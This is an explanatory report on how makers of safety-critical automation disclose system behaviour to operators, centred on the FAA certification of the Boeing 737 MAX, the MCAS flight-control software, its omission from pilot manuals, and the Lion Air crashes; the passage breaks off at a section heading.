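# When operators are not told how their automation works: disclosure by the makers of safety-critical systems

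## What must the supervisor of an automated system know, and who is supposed to tell them?

Many safety-critical machines now run largely by themselves. An autopilot holds an airliner on course, a protection system shuts down a reactor that goes outside its limits, and a computer sets the dose that a radiotherapy machine delivers. People still supervise the automation, and they have to notice when it fails and take over. The person who does this (a pilot, a reactor operator, a radiotherapy technician) is the operator. The airline, utility or hospital that buys the machine and employs the operator is the operating organisation.

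Operators rarely help design the systems they supervise. Most of what they know about these systems comes from manuals and courses, which get their facts directly or indirectly from the manufacturer. Operators can manage without a wiring diagram, but it is much harder to supervise a system without knowing that it has an uncommanded function (an action it takes with no order from the operator) or what its failure modes are (the ways it can go wrong and what each looks like from the operator's seat).

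Psychologists call an operator's beliefs about how a system works, which he or she uses to predict what it will do, a mental model. According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots do not need to know the engineering details, but they must know how the automation obtains information, what it controls and what targets it is set to reach. An operator whose mental model is wrong or incomplete may experience an "automation surprise", which the computer scientist Rushby defines as a system behaving differently than its operator expects. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list questions that pilots ask when this happens, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" They found the potential for surprise greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction,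 the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews mostly noticed the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from their displays, and by then there could be too little time to recover. Cockpits have changed since 1998, but Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still considered such surprises a significant safety concern. He also described a split between researchers who look for the cause in the individual's thinking and those who look for it in how people and machines make sense of a situation together. Telling operators more can close gaps in their mental models, but it does not improve weak feedback from the system.

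### The route from designer to pilot

In commercial aviation, information about an automated function passes through a series of documents, each with its own author and its own reader at the regulator. In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner, or a new version of an old one, applies to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for a type certificate, which approves the design. According to the FAA's proposed rule *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), the manufacturer normally sends a certification plan with the application, listing the regulations that apply, the ways it will show that the design meets them, and the documents it will produce as evidence.

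The safety assessment is the most important of these documents for the operator, who will probably never read it. In it the manufacturer works out what can fail, how severe the result would be and how rare the failure must therefore be. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which examines what happens if each function stops or misbehaves. They then trace the effects of individual component failures on the wider system, and work back from each dangerous outcome to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The manufacturer and its suppliers do all of this, and the FAA reviews and accepts the result, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the US. The FAA also authorises some organisations, including nearly every US maker of large transport aircraft,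 to make findings on its behalf, so one part of a company can review a safety assessment that another part wrote.

Some of the information in the assessment passes into the Airplane Flight Manual, which the manufacturer supplies and the FAA approves. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance on safety assessments, states that the manual must describe the procedures for a crew to follow after a failure. It also asks the manufacturer for a way to ensure that the manual includes every crew action the assessment relies on. Because these requirements concern actions, a pilot can learn from a procedure which switch to move without learning what function made the switch necessary.

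In a separate process for training, the manufacturer proposes a course and a panel of FAA staff, the Flight Standardization Board, tries it out. According to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), the board picks pilots, gives them the proposed training, tests whether it worked, and publishes a report recommending training. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the board also sets the minimum differences training, the instruction a pilot needs to move from one version to the other. Its five levels, A to E, range from reading material to simulator sessions and flight. Versions under one type certificate share a pilot qualification if the differences between them require no training above level D. Airlines benefit from a low level because every simulator hour costs money and takes a pilot off the roster.

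The board sees only what the manufacturer presents to it. The FAA warns that if the board meets during reliability flights, it may not be able to evaluate the final flight manual. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reported that a December 2021 policy added ordinary airline pilots to the evaluations, alongside test pilots.

Airlines then use the board's report to write their own training programmes, manuals and checklists. FAA inspectors approve the programmes, and in earlier guidance the FAA described the report as a recommended basis for that approval. Pilots receive information only at this point, from a course, a set of manuals and, in flight, the instruments. The aircraft must be designed so that the crew learn of unsafe conditions in time to act, although the FAA accepts that the aircraft's behaviour may sometimes be enough to alert them without a light or a message.

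Once an aircraft is in service, airlines and manufacturers must also report certain problems to the FAA. The agency reasoned in 1969 that manufacturers had the expertise to judge how serious a failure was, and it later required them to report listed failures, malfunctions and defects. According to the FAA, they must do so within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day. If the agency finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to change the aircraft or its procedures.

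### Why the crew's knowledge is part of the safety calculation

The operator's knowledge matters near the beginning of this route, because the severity of a failure depends partly on what the crew does about it, and the severity determines how often the failure may happen. The FAA uses the following severity classes, plus a class for failures with no effect on safety, for which it sets no limit on how often they may happen.

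| Class of failure | Effect on the aircraft and passengers | Effect on the flight crew | Permitted average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, physical discomfort | Slightly more work | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | Too overloaded to be reliable | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ |
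| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The higher figure in each range is the limit, and any rarer failure complies. The FAA qualifies every figure with "on the order of" because failure rates for components are seldom precise. In the two most severe classes, a calculated rate up to three times the limit may still pass. The four-class scheme was used in practice before it entered the FAA's formal guidance. The 1988 guidance, in place until 2024, put all failures between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ into a single "major" class. Some manufacturers worked from a later draft that separated out the hazardous failures, and the FAA commonly accepted their assessments. In August 2024, the FAA's final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardised the criteria across aircraft systems.

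A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one event in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, a failure at the limit for catastrophic failures would have about a 9 per cent chance of happening at least once, while a failure at the limit for major failures would happen about 900 times.

Now take an imaginary automatic function that moves a control surface when a sensor reports a dangerous condition. The sensor breaks and the function acts when it should not. If the crew does nothing, the aircraft crashes, so the failure is catastrophic and its limit is 10⁻⁹. But the analyst may reason that any competent crew would see what was happening and switch the function off within seconds. What remains is then a few moments of hard work in the cockpit. That is a major failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁵, and

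10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 10,000.

The lower classification allows the same sensor failure to occur 10,000 times as often, although nothing in the machine has changed. If the failure were classed as catastrophic, the designer would normally have to add a second sensor or some other safeguard, because no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. That rule does not apply to major failures. The FAA will also usually accept a less thorough analysis of major failures, sometimes only a design review and a good service record for similar equipment.

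Meeting the limit therefore depends on the assumption about the crew. If the function misfires at a rate *f* and crews fail to recover in a fraction *q* of cases, aircraft are lost at a rate of *f* × *q*. With *f* at 10⁻⁵, keeping losses down to 10⁻⁹ requires a *q* of 10⁻⁴, or one failed recovery in 10,000. If one crew in ten does not work out what is happening, the rate of loss is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the limit. In practice, nobody calculates *q*. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew error. If the crew can recognise the failure and the response does not overload them, it allows the analyst to treat the corrective action as satisfactorily accomplished, which in effect sets *q* to zero.

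To justify that zero, the manufacturer should verify that the system gives the indications on which the crew is to act, that crews will recognise them, and that crews can reasonably be expected to complete the action in time. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength. The FAA also wants the analyst to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, to take account of crew training, and not to use crew action as a substitute for sound design. Recognition depends on what the crew knows. A crew that has never heard of a function, or does not know what its failure looks like, may mistake the signs for another fault and work through the wrong checklist. The calculation then assumes a recovery that will not happen, and the failure still belongs in the class the analyst started with.

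When a failure has one clear symptom, a crew may well need to recognise only that symptom. If the nose keeps dropping and a single procedure stops it, the cause can wait until the aircraft is on the ground. The case for this is weaker when one fault sets off several warnings together, or when the behaviour comes and goes. MCAS, software on the 737 MAX, could push the nose down without a pilot's command. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" on the assumption that pilots would respond in time. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately allowed for the effect of multiple alerts when it made that assumption.

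The procedure is also circular in a way that works against disclosure. The NTSB points out that the class of a failure drives the requirements for crew procedures and training as well as for equipment. An analyst who assumes that pilots will cope with a failure gives it a milder class, which weakens the case for teaching pilots about it.

### What can be missing, and how it goes missing

An operator may not know that a function exists. They then have no mental model of it to correct, and will attribute its effects to something else. Or they may know how the function behaves in normal use but not how it can fail, for instance that one bad sensor can trigger it.

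Knowledge can also go out of date. A manufacturer may change the software so that the function acts more strongly, or in conditions where it used to stay idle, while operators still rely on what they learned about the earlier version. This can happen to a regulator as easily as to a pilot, and an approval based on an outdated description is unreliable.

An operator may understand that a component can fail without knowing that it did so last month at another company. The US reporting duty requires the manufacturer to tell the FAA. Whether a foreign airline hears of the failure depends on what the agency and the manufacturer do next.

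A warning that does not work is in some ways worse than no warning, because the operator takes its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The FAA treats the loss of a warning as a failure in itself, classed as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. If a fault would be catastrophic without a warning, the probability of the fault and the loss of its warning occurring together must meet the 10⁻⁹ limit. These rules protect the operator against a warning that breaks, but offer less protection against one that never worked as the manual describes. In that case, the operator is relying on a false statement in the manual and has no reason to check it.

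Operators may lack any of this information because someone conceals it, because someone judges that they do not need it, or because someone sends it but it never arrives. Concealment means that people at the manufacturer know a regulator or an operator would want the information and deliberately withhold it. Showing concealment requires evidence of what those people knew and intended, and penalties are the natural response to it.

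A judgement that operators do not need to know something is harder to assess, because it is often correct. Nobody can teach a pilot everything about a modern aircraft, and one training manager told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building a system that "takes more time than we have for training people". Woods and Sarter also describe strong economic and competitive pressure to shorten training, so those who decide what to leave out may well profit from leaving it out. Penalties for lying would not change the mind of an engineer who sincerely believes that an existing checklist covers the case, but a second opinion from someone with no stake in the length of the course might.

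When information never reaches the operator, it has usually been lost between organisations. An airline may file a manufacturer's bulletin without passing it on, or a revised page may reach the training department after the course has run. Everyone involved may have acted in good faith, and the useful remedy is to confirm that the person at the controls has received the information and understood it.

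The three can be difficult to tell apart from outside. In its summary of the investigations into the 737 MAX, the FAA writes that Boeing "inadequately disclosed" certain information about the design to the agency, a phrase that could describe any of them. It would not describe a manufacturer that never ran the test that would have revealed the failure, because that manufacturer has nothing to disclose. The fault in that case lies in its safety assessment.

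## How was the 737 MAX approved without its pilots being told of an automatic flight control?

Malindo Air, a Malaysian airline, flew the first paying passengers on a 737 MAX in May 2017. The aircraft's manuals and training material gave pilots no information about MCAS, although the FAA and many people at Boeing knew it existed. Boeing had made MCAS far more powerful during development, and its staff had asked the FAA to leave it out of the material pilots would read.

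Much of the documentary record comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans disputed it. It is most reliable where it reproduces Boeing's own emails and least reliable on motive. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), which settled a criminal charge against Boeing, also documents the last year before the aircraft entered service, in a statement of facts that the company accepted as true.

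### Why the new engines led to new software

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. The 737 sits low because it was designed in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand. The engines on the previous version, the 737 NG, cleared the ground by only 17 inches. Larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

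This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. In the wind-up turn, a tightening, corkscrew-like turn that manufacturers fly at high speed for certification, the MAX's nose tended to pitch up and the pilot felt the control column slacken, although the rules require smooth resistance. No airline crew would expect to fly such a turn with passengers aboard, but the FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft if Boeing had not fixed the problem. Boeing's engineers first considered putting small metal vanes on the wings, but these proved unsatisfactory, so they used software instead.

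MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A pilot who pulls or pushes the column moves the elevator, a hinged flap along the stabilizer's rear edge. Pilots normally adjust the stabilizer, the larger surface, to trim the aircraft so that they don't have to keep constant pressure on the column. When MCAS registered a high angle of attack, it turned the stabilizer to push the nose down. This was an unusual use of the stabilizer, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing was using the stabilizer to change how the column felt, and if the stabilizer moved far enough, it could overpower the elevator.

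Boeing had already installed a function called MCAS on the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. The tanker's version read at least two angle-of-attack sensors, had limited power, and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. The pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column. Boeing kept none of these safeguards in the version that entered service on the MAX.

### How MCAS grew

Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on either side of the nose. MCAS used only one at a time, switching sides from flight to flight, so it could not check a false reading against the other sensor. Angle-of-attack sensors stick out of the fuselage and are easy to damage. The House committee cites a count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which jetways, birds or other hazards damaged these sensors on US aircraft.

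A broken sensor mattered less in the original design, because MCAS activated only when it detected a high g-force (the force that presses people into their seats in a tight turn) as well as a high angle of attack, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots later found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to correct this, and the leaders of the MAX programme approved the change on 30 March 2016. The new version had to move the stabilizer further, because a control surface has less effect at low speed, when air flows over it more slowly.

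| | MCAS as first designed | MCAS as it entered service |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Handling in high-speed wind-up turns | The same, and handling near a stall at low speed |
| Speed range | About Mach 0.6 to 0.8 | About Mach 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Largest stabilizer movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| What could set it off | High g-force together with a high angle of attack | A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor |

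The new range covered nearly all the speeds at which the aircraft flies, including those around take-off and landing. MCAS could also activate repeatedly while the sensor reading stayed high, so its movements could add up.

Several Boeing engineers came close to identifying the danger. In December 2015 one of them, who was authorised to make findings on the FAA's behalf, asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, and the same engineer recommended that Boeing look into it. When another engineer asked what a faulty sensor would do, a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Someone else pointed out that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, but did not regard that as a safety problem.

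Participants in a review meeting on 22 June 2016 concluded that other systems would react to a faulty sensor, that the effect of MCAS was small by comparison, and that Boeing did not need to redesign it or fly more tests. Boeing later told the House committee that its experts had expected crews to manage with well-understood techniques. The committee also found that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. At least some of the people who could have warned the FAA therefore either did not know about the failure mode or thought it harmless.

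### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Boeing based this rating on a comparison with a runaway stabilizer, a familiar fault in which the electric trim motor suddenly drives the stabilizer towards the end of its travel. Pilots learn to recognise this fault and cut power to the motor with two switches. According to the House committee, FAA guidance presumes that they will do so within four seconds, and Boeing assumed the same response to MCAS.

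But the cockpit would look different in the two cases. MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, and the pilot could trim against it between bursts. A bad angle-of-attack reading also affects other instruments, so the crew would face several warnings at once that seemed unrelated to the stabilizer.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might need more than four seconds to respond. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". From July 2015, a Boeing design document recorded that pilots typically responded in about four seconds, but that if they took more than ten, they could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast. Boeing repeated the finding in six updates to the document by 2018. It never told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about the finding, and no rule specifically required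 it to.

One slow response cannot show how often airline crews would respond slowly, but it does show that it was unsafe to assume no recoveries would fail, and the "major" classification rested on that assumption. The test also took place more than three years before Boeing enlarged MCAS, and a company test pilot was much better placed to respond than an airline pilot who had never heard of the system.

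The same comparison supported the decision to say nothing to pilots, since the checklist for a runaway stabilizer would also cover an MCAS fault.

### The plan to call it an addition to Speed Trim

Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to be able to move to the MAX with no more than level B differences training. Pilots can complete level B training in a matter of hours on a computer or tablet, whereas level D generally requires a session in a full-flight simulator. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House committee that level B was a design objective. Based on Boeing's own estimate of the cost, the Department of Justice calculated that the company saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training. Boeing had also agreed to cut at least $1 million from the price of each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines, which flew only 737s, if the MAX required simulator training.

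Boeing employees were already worried about the effect on training in 2013. On 4 May Teal sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues. One was how to keep differences training within 16 hours at level B, and his concerns included an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary. Later that month a group of employees met to discuss what to call the function. They began their entry in Boeing's compliance database with the problem that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. They proposed looking into whether Boeing could drop the name MCAS and describe the function as a revised form of Speed Trim, an existing function that also moves the stabilizer automatically.

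An email of 7 June 2013 recorded the group's decision. If Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, there might be "greater certification and training impact", so staff would keep using the name internally but present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. The group put this plan to a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA, who agreed.

Boeing rejects the House committee's interpretation. In a September 2020 letter, it pointed out that the team had chosen to keep the name, and it said that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS to the FAA and that calling it part of Speed Trim was technically accurate, but objects to the reason for choosing that description. The 2013 records support this objection because they mention cost, certification and training but not whether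 the description would help anyone understand the aircraft. No senior Boeing official attended the meeting, so the records do not show that the company's leaders ordered the plan.

Boeing also dropped a warning light that would have made pilots aware of MCAS. A November 2012 design memo included a light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate when needed. Boeing later merged this warning into the existing Speed Trim failure light. In May 2014, staff noted that a failure would be minor with a warning and major without one, and wondered what a crew could do about such a failure anyway.

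### What the FAA's engineers knew

One group at the FAA decides whether an aircraft meets the airworthiness standards. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides what training pilots need and publishes the Flight Standardization Board's report. The two groups have different staff and managers, and separate teams at Boeing supplied them with information. Boeing could therefore tell the FAA something without telling the people who decided on training.

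Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff that it had expanded MCAS, and it says that FAA personnel saw the new version operate during test flights. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, quoted by the House committee, reported that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the use of MCAS at low speed. Information reached the FAA in fragments and went to groups that had little contact with one another. The reviewers believed that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document in which the agency works through an unusual design feature. The issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. None of the 88 issue papers in the MAX's certification was specifically about MCAS.

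The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar view in June 2020. Boeing's early briefings contained limited information and presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not examine it in detail. The 2013 plan aimed for roughly this effect, but the inspector general's finding does not show that the plan caused it.

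The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, including 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. It first kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's stabilizer analysis and delegated the approval. The following month it rejected the flight control computer analysis because some information needed correcting, but authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. The international reviewers described "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who carried out certification work, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

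None of this necessarily broke a rule. When a manufacturer changes an existing aircraft, it must show that the changed parts, and the parts they affect, meet the requirements, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure. It concluded that the procedure works well enough for separate changes but does not deal adequately with their combined effect or with human factors. After the first crash, the FAA drafted its own review of how it had certified MCAS. According to the House committee, which read the draft, the agency found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no failure to comply with the regulations.

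### How MCAS disappeared from the manual and the training

The training group's information about MCAS was simpler and more outdated. In June 2015 Boeing employees had told the group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was correct at the time.

The meeting that approved the enlarged version of MCAS began at 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11.16 that morning Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, emailed an official in the training group to ask permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", meaning in conditions that airline pilots would not meet. The official, who did not know about the enlargement, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew what the meeting had decided when he sent the email, and messages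 he wrote that November suggest that he did not.

On 16 August 2016 the training group provisionally set the training requirement at level B. In an email that day the chief technical pilot acknowledged that this assumed no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. Two years earlier he had written that if Boeing lost level B, people would blame him for costing it tens of millions of dollars. On 10 November 2016, while discussing a different change to the flight controls, he warned colleagues that admitting a new difference to the regulators would be "a huge threat" to the training decision.

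Five days later he was flying the MAX in a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He wrote to another technical pilot that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2 and was "running rampant". The colleague replied that they would have to update the manual's description of Speed Trim. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," the chief technical pilot wrote. His colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because "no one told us that was the case".

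According to the Department of Justice statement, a member of the FAA's training group then asked the chief technical pilot about the simulator session, and he did not mention the change. A senior Boeing engineer confirmed to the pilot that MCAS could activate outside wind-up turns and suggested whom to ask for details. On 17 November the FAA sent Boeing a draft of its training report. Boeing returned it five days later with the pilot's proposal to delete a reference to MCAS. He said both sides had agreed to leave it out because MCAS lay outside the normal operating envelope, and he reminded the FAA of this in January 2017. The FAA deleted the reference and in July published the report, which required level B training and did not mention MCAS. US airlines' manuals and courses also omitted it.

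According to the statement, the two technical pilots intentionally concealed the change to protect the level B decision. Boeing accepted this account, but the chief technical pilot was not a party to the agreement. Prosecutors later charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022, which means the government did not prove its case against him beyond reasonable doubt. Even so, the dates and wording of the messages show that the training group was relying on an outdated description and that two people at Boeing had reason to know it.

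### Boeing's reason for the omission

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, explained the omission to the House committee in October 2019. He said the training material was meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, "rather than try to educate them on the system details". He said Boeing wanted to get the manual right, "so we don't add more information than what is useful for the pilots". In January 2019, after the first crash, Boeing had similarly told the FAA that its reason for leaving MCAS out was still valid, because MCAS made no difference to the knowledge or skills that pilots needed.

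This reasoning was plausible for the original MCAS, because pilots would hardly benefit from studying a weak function that acted only in a manoeuvre they never flew. After March 2016 MCAS no longer fit that description, but Boeing kept giving the training group the same justification. Boeing could still argue that a familiar checklist covered any fault, but it had not tested this on crews facing all the warnings that a broken sensor would set off. The 2013 records also show that usefulness to pilots was not the only consideration.

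Investigators disagree about how far the responsibility extends. The Department of Justice attributed the deception to the two technical pilots. It found that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. It also noted that other Boeing employees had told the airworthiness staff about the expanded MCAS. Boeing too blamed the two pilots, according to WGBH's *Boeing to Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes* (2021). The House committee traced the problem to 2013 and to the programme's commercial aims, but conceded it was difficult to tell intentional deception from poor judgement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members did not have to agree on their recommendations, asked whether inadequate communication contributed to the failure to consider what a "much more aggressive" MCAS might do.

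Some of this disagreement comes from the investigators' different tasks. Prosecutors need identifiable people who intended to deceive, while the international reviewers were examining a certification process. Still, the actions of two technical pilots in late 2016 cannot explain why the person responsible for informing the training group discovered the change by accident, seven and a half months after Boeing's managers approved it. Boeing evidently had no reliable way to tell the staff who dealt with training about a design change. But even in November 2016, almost four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, an honest email would have given the agency a chance to reconsider both the manual and the level of training.

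### An alert that did not work

Boeing also delivered most of the aircraft with an alert that did not work. The angle-of-attack disagreement alert was meant to display a message when the two sensors gave different readings. Boeing intended it to be standard on every MAX, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with a separate angle-of-attack gauge, which was an optional extra. About 80 per cent of the fleet did not have the gauge.

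Boeing discovered the fault in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, and put off fixing it until a later software update. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash, in October 2018. The House committee criticised Boeing's lack of transparency. In this case Boeing could not argue that it was sparing pilots unnecessary detail, because it had already decided that they should have the alert.

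A working alert would have warned the crew that one of the two sensors was wrong, but it would not have stopped MCAS, which never compared them. To connect the alert with the stabilizer's movement, pilots would also have had to know that MCAS existed and relied on a single sensor.

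## Would pilots who knew about MCAS have saved the two flights?

On three flights, a bad angle-of-attack sensor set off MCAS repeatedly soon after take-off. The crew of Lion Air 043 knew nothing about MCAS and landed safely. The next morning the same aircraft, flying as Lion Air 610 with a different crew who also knew nothing about MCAS, crashed into the Java Sea. Boeing and the FAA then issued instructions for dealing with the fault. Four months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 carried out the main instruction but still crashed.

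| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Left sensor's reading compared with the right | About 21° higher | About 21° higher | About 59° higher |
| Warning before the flight | An engineer told the captain about a replaced sensor | The fault was in the aircraft's log, but the crew did not discuss it | Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions |
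| Did the crew cut off the electric trim? | Yes, and they left it off after one failed attempt to restore it | No | Yes, but they apparently restored it before the crash |
| Deaths | None | 189 | 157 |

It is hard to tell from what happened to the crews whether knowing about MCAS helped. It appears to have made no difference, but the crews also differed in how much help they had, how fast they were flying and how far out of trim the aircraft was when they acted.

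### Lion Air 043

The Lion Air aircraft had been showing faulty speed and altitude indications since 26 October. An engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor two days later, but the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, said in its final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that a proper installation test should have caught the error. The engineer offered photographs of the test as evidence, but they showed a different aircraft.

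Flight 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta at about 14:20 UTC, with a third pilot qualified on the MAX in the cockpit's spare seat. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for the remaining 96 minutes of the flight. A message then warned that the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings disagreed. The captain decided that his instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer, whose instruments were working.

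As the captain looked down for the checklists, the third pilot told him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the control column heavy. The captain noticed that each time the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down a few seconds later. After three such movements he treated the problem as a runaway stabilizer, and at 14:28:08 he used the two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor. A few minutes later he reconnected the motor, but the movement returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed at 15:56.

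The captain found the right remedy without knowing the cause of the problem, which is the best evidence for Boeing's view that pilots did not need to know about MCAS. But he took longer than the four seconds Boeing had assumed, since the first automatic movement alone lasted 10 seconds. He also had unusual advantages, with a colleague flying and another pilot watching. KNKT thought his conversation with the engineer before the flight might have helped him too.

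His ignorance of MCAS probably mattered more after he landed. In the maintenance log he recorded disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for the system that gives the control column its feel. He did not mention the cutout switches or the stick shaker, which he thought the airspeed fault had caused. In a separate safety report he attributed what MCAS had done to Speed Trim, the closest system he knew, writing that it was "running to the wrong direction".

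The engineer in Jakarta, working from the log, flushed the left side's air-pressure sensing system, tested it and released the aircraft. The procedures for the logged faults did not require him to check the angle-of-attack sensors' readings, so they could not have revealed the cause. KNKT concluded that if the angle-of-attack disagreement alert had worked, the crew would most likely have reported it, and the maintenance procedure for that alert would have revealed the bad sensor. A captain who knew that this sensor could move the stabilizer would also have had good reason to mention it to the engineer.

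KNKT also criticised the captain for leaving the stick shaker out of his report, which the airline's rules required him to include. It considered his decision to continue to Jakarta highly unusual. Boeing had records of 27 flights in which a 737's stick shaker was active, and the crew turned back or diverted in 21 of them. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the captain's report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

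### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at 23:20 UTC, early on 29 October local time. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. Nine seconds later the first officer reported that the airspeeds disagreed and asked whether the captain wanted to return, but got no answer. At 23:21:37 the captain asked him to perform the memory items for unreliable airspeed, which pilots must know by heart. The first officer did not perform them.

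At 23:22:33 the flaps, which give the wing extra lift at low speed, finished retracting, and the stabilizer moved nose-down for 10 seconds. The captain ordered the flaps out again. MCAS worked only with the flaps fully retracted, so extending them disabled it for more than two and a half minutes, though the crew would have had no indication of this in the cockpit. The flaps then went back in without any discussion on the voice recorder, and at 23:25:27 MCAS resumed.

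According to the NTSB, MCAS and the crew moved the stabilizer back and forth more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The captain kept control by trimming nose-up after each automatic movement while the first officer read the checklist for unreliable airspeed. One step required the aircraft to be stable and in trim, which MCAS made impossible. Air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes because the pilots had reported a flight control problem without declaring an emergency.

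At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over but did not mention how much he had been trimming. KNKT's timeline of the next minute gives the trim position in units, where a lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim in response | Lowest trim position | Force on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not given |
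| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds in two inputs | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb |

The captain had held altitude with the trim above 5 units. The first officer pulled harder and harder on the column but trimmed too little. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and the flight data recording stopped at 23:31:54.

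KNKT found weaknesses in the crew as well as in the aircraft. Instructors had noted that the first officer had difficulty handling the aircraft and identifying checklists, and had told the captain to improve his teamwork. On the flight, the first officer struggled with the checklist for unreliable airspeed even though it was listed on the cover of the handbook. These weaknesses make it hard to be confident that a description of MCAS in the manual would have saved this flight.

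Still, information about MCAS was most likely to have helped here. More than nine minutes passed between the first 10-second movement and the crash, and the captain controlled the aircraft for most of that time. If he had known that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, he would have had a reason to leave them extended. If he had known that a faulty sensor could cause both the stick shaker and the stabilizer movements, he might have asked for a different checklist.

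### What Boeing and the FAA told pilots in November 2018

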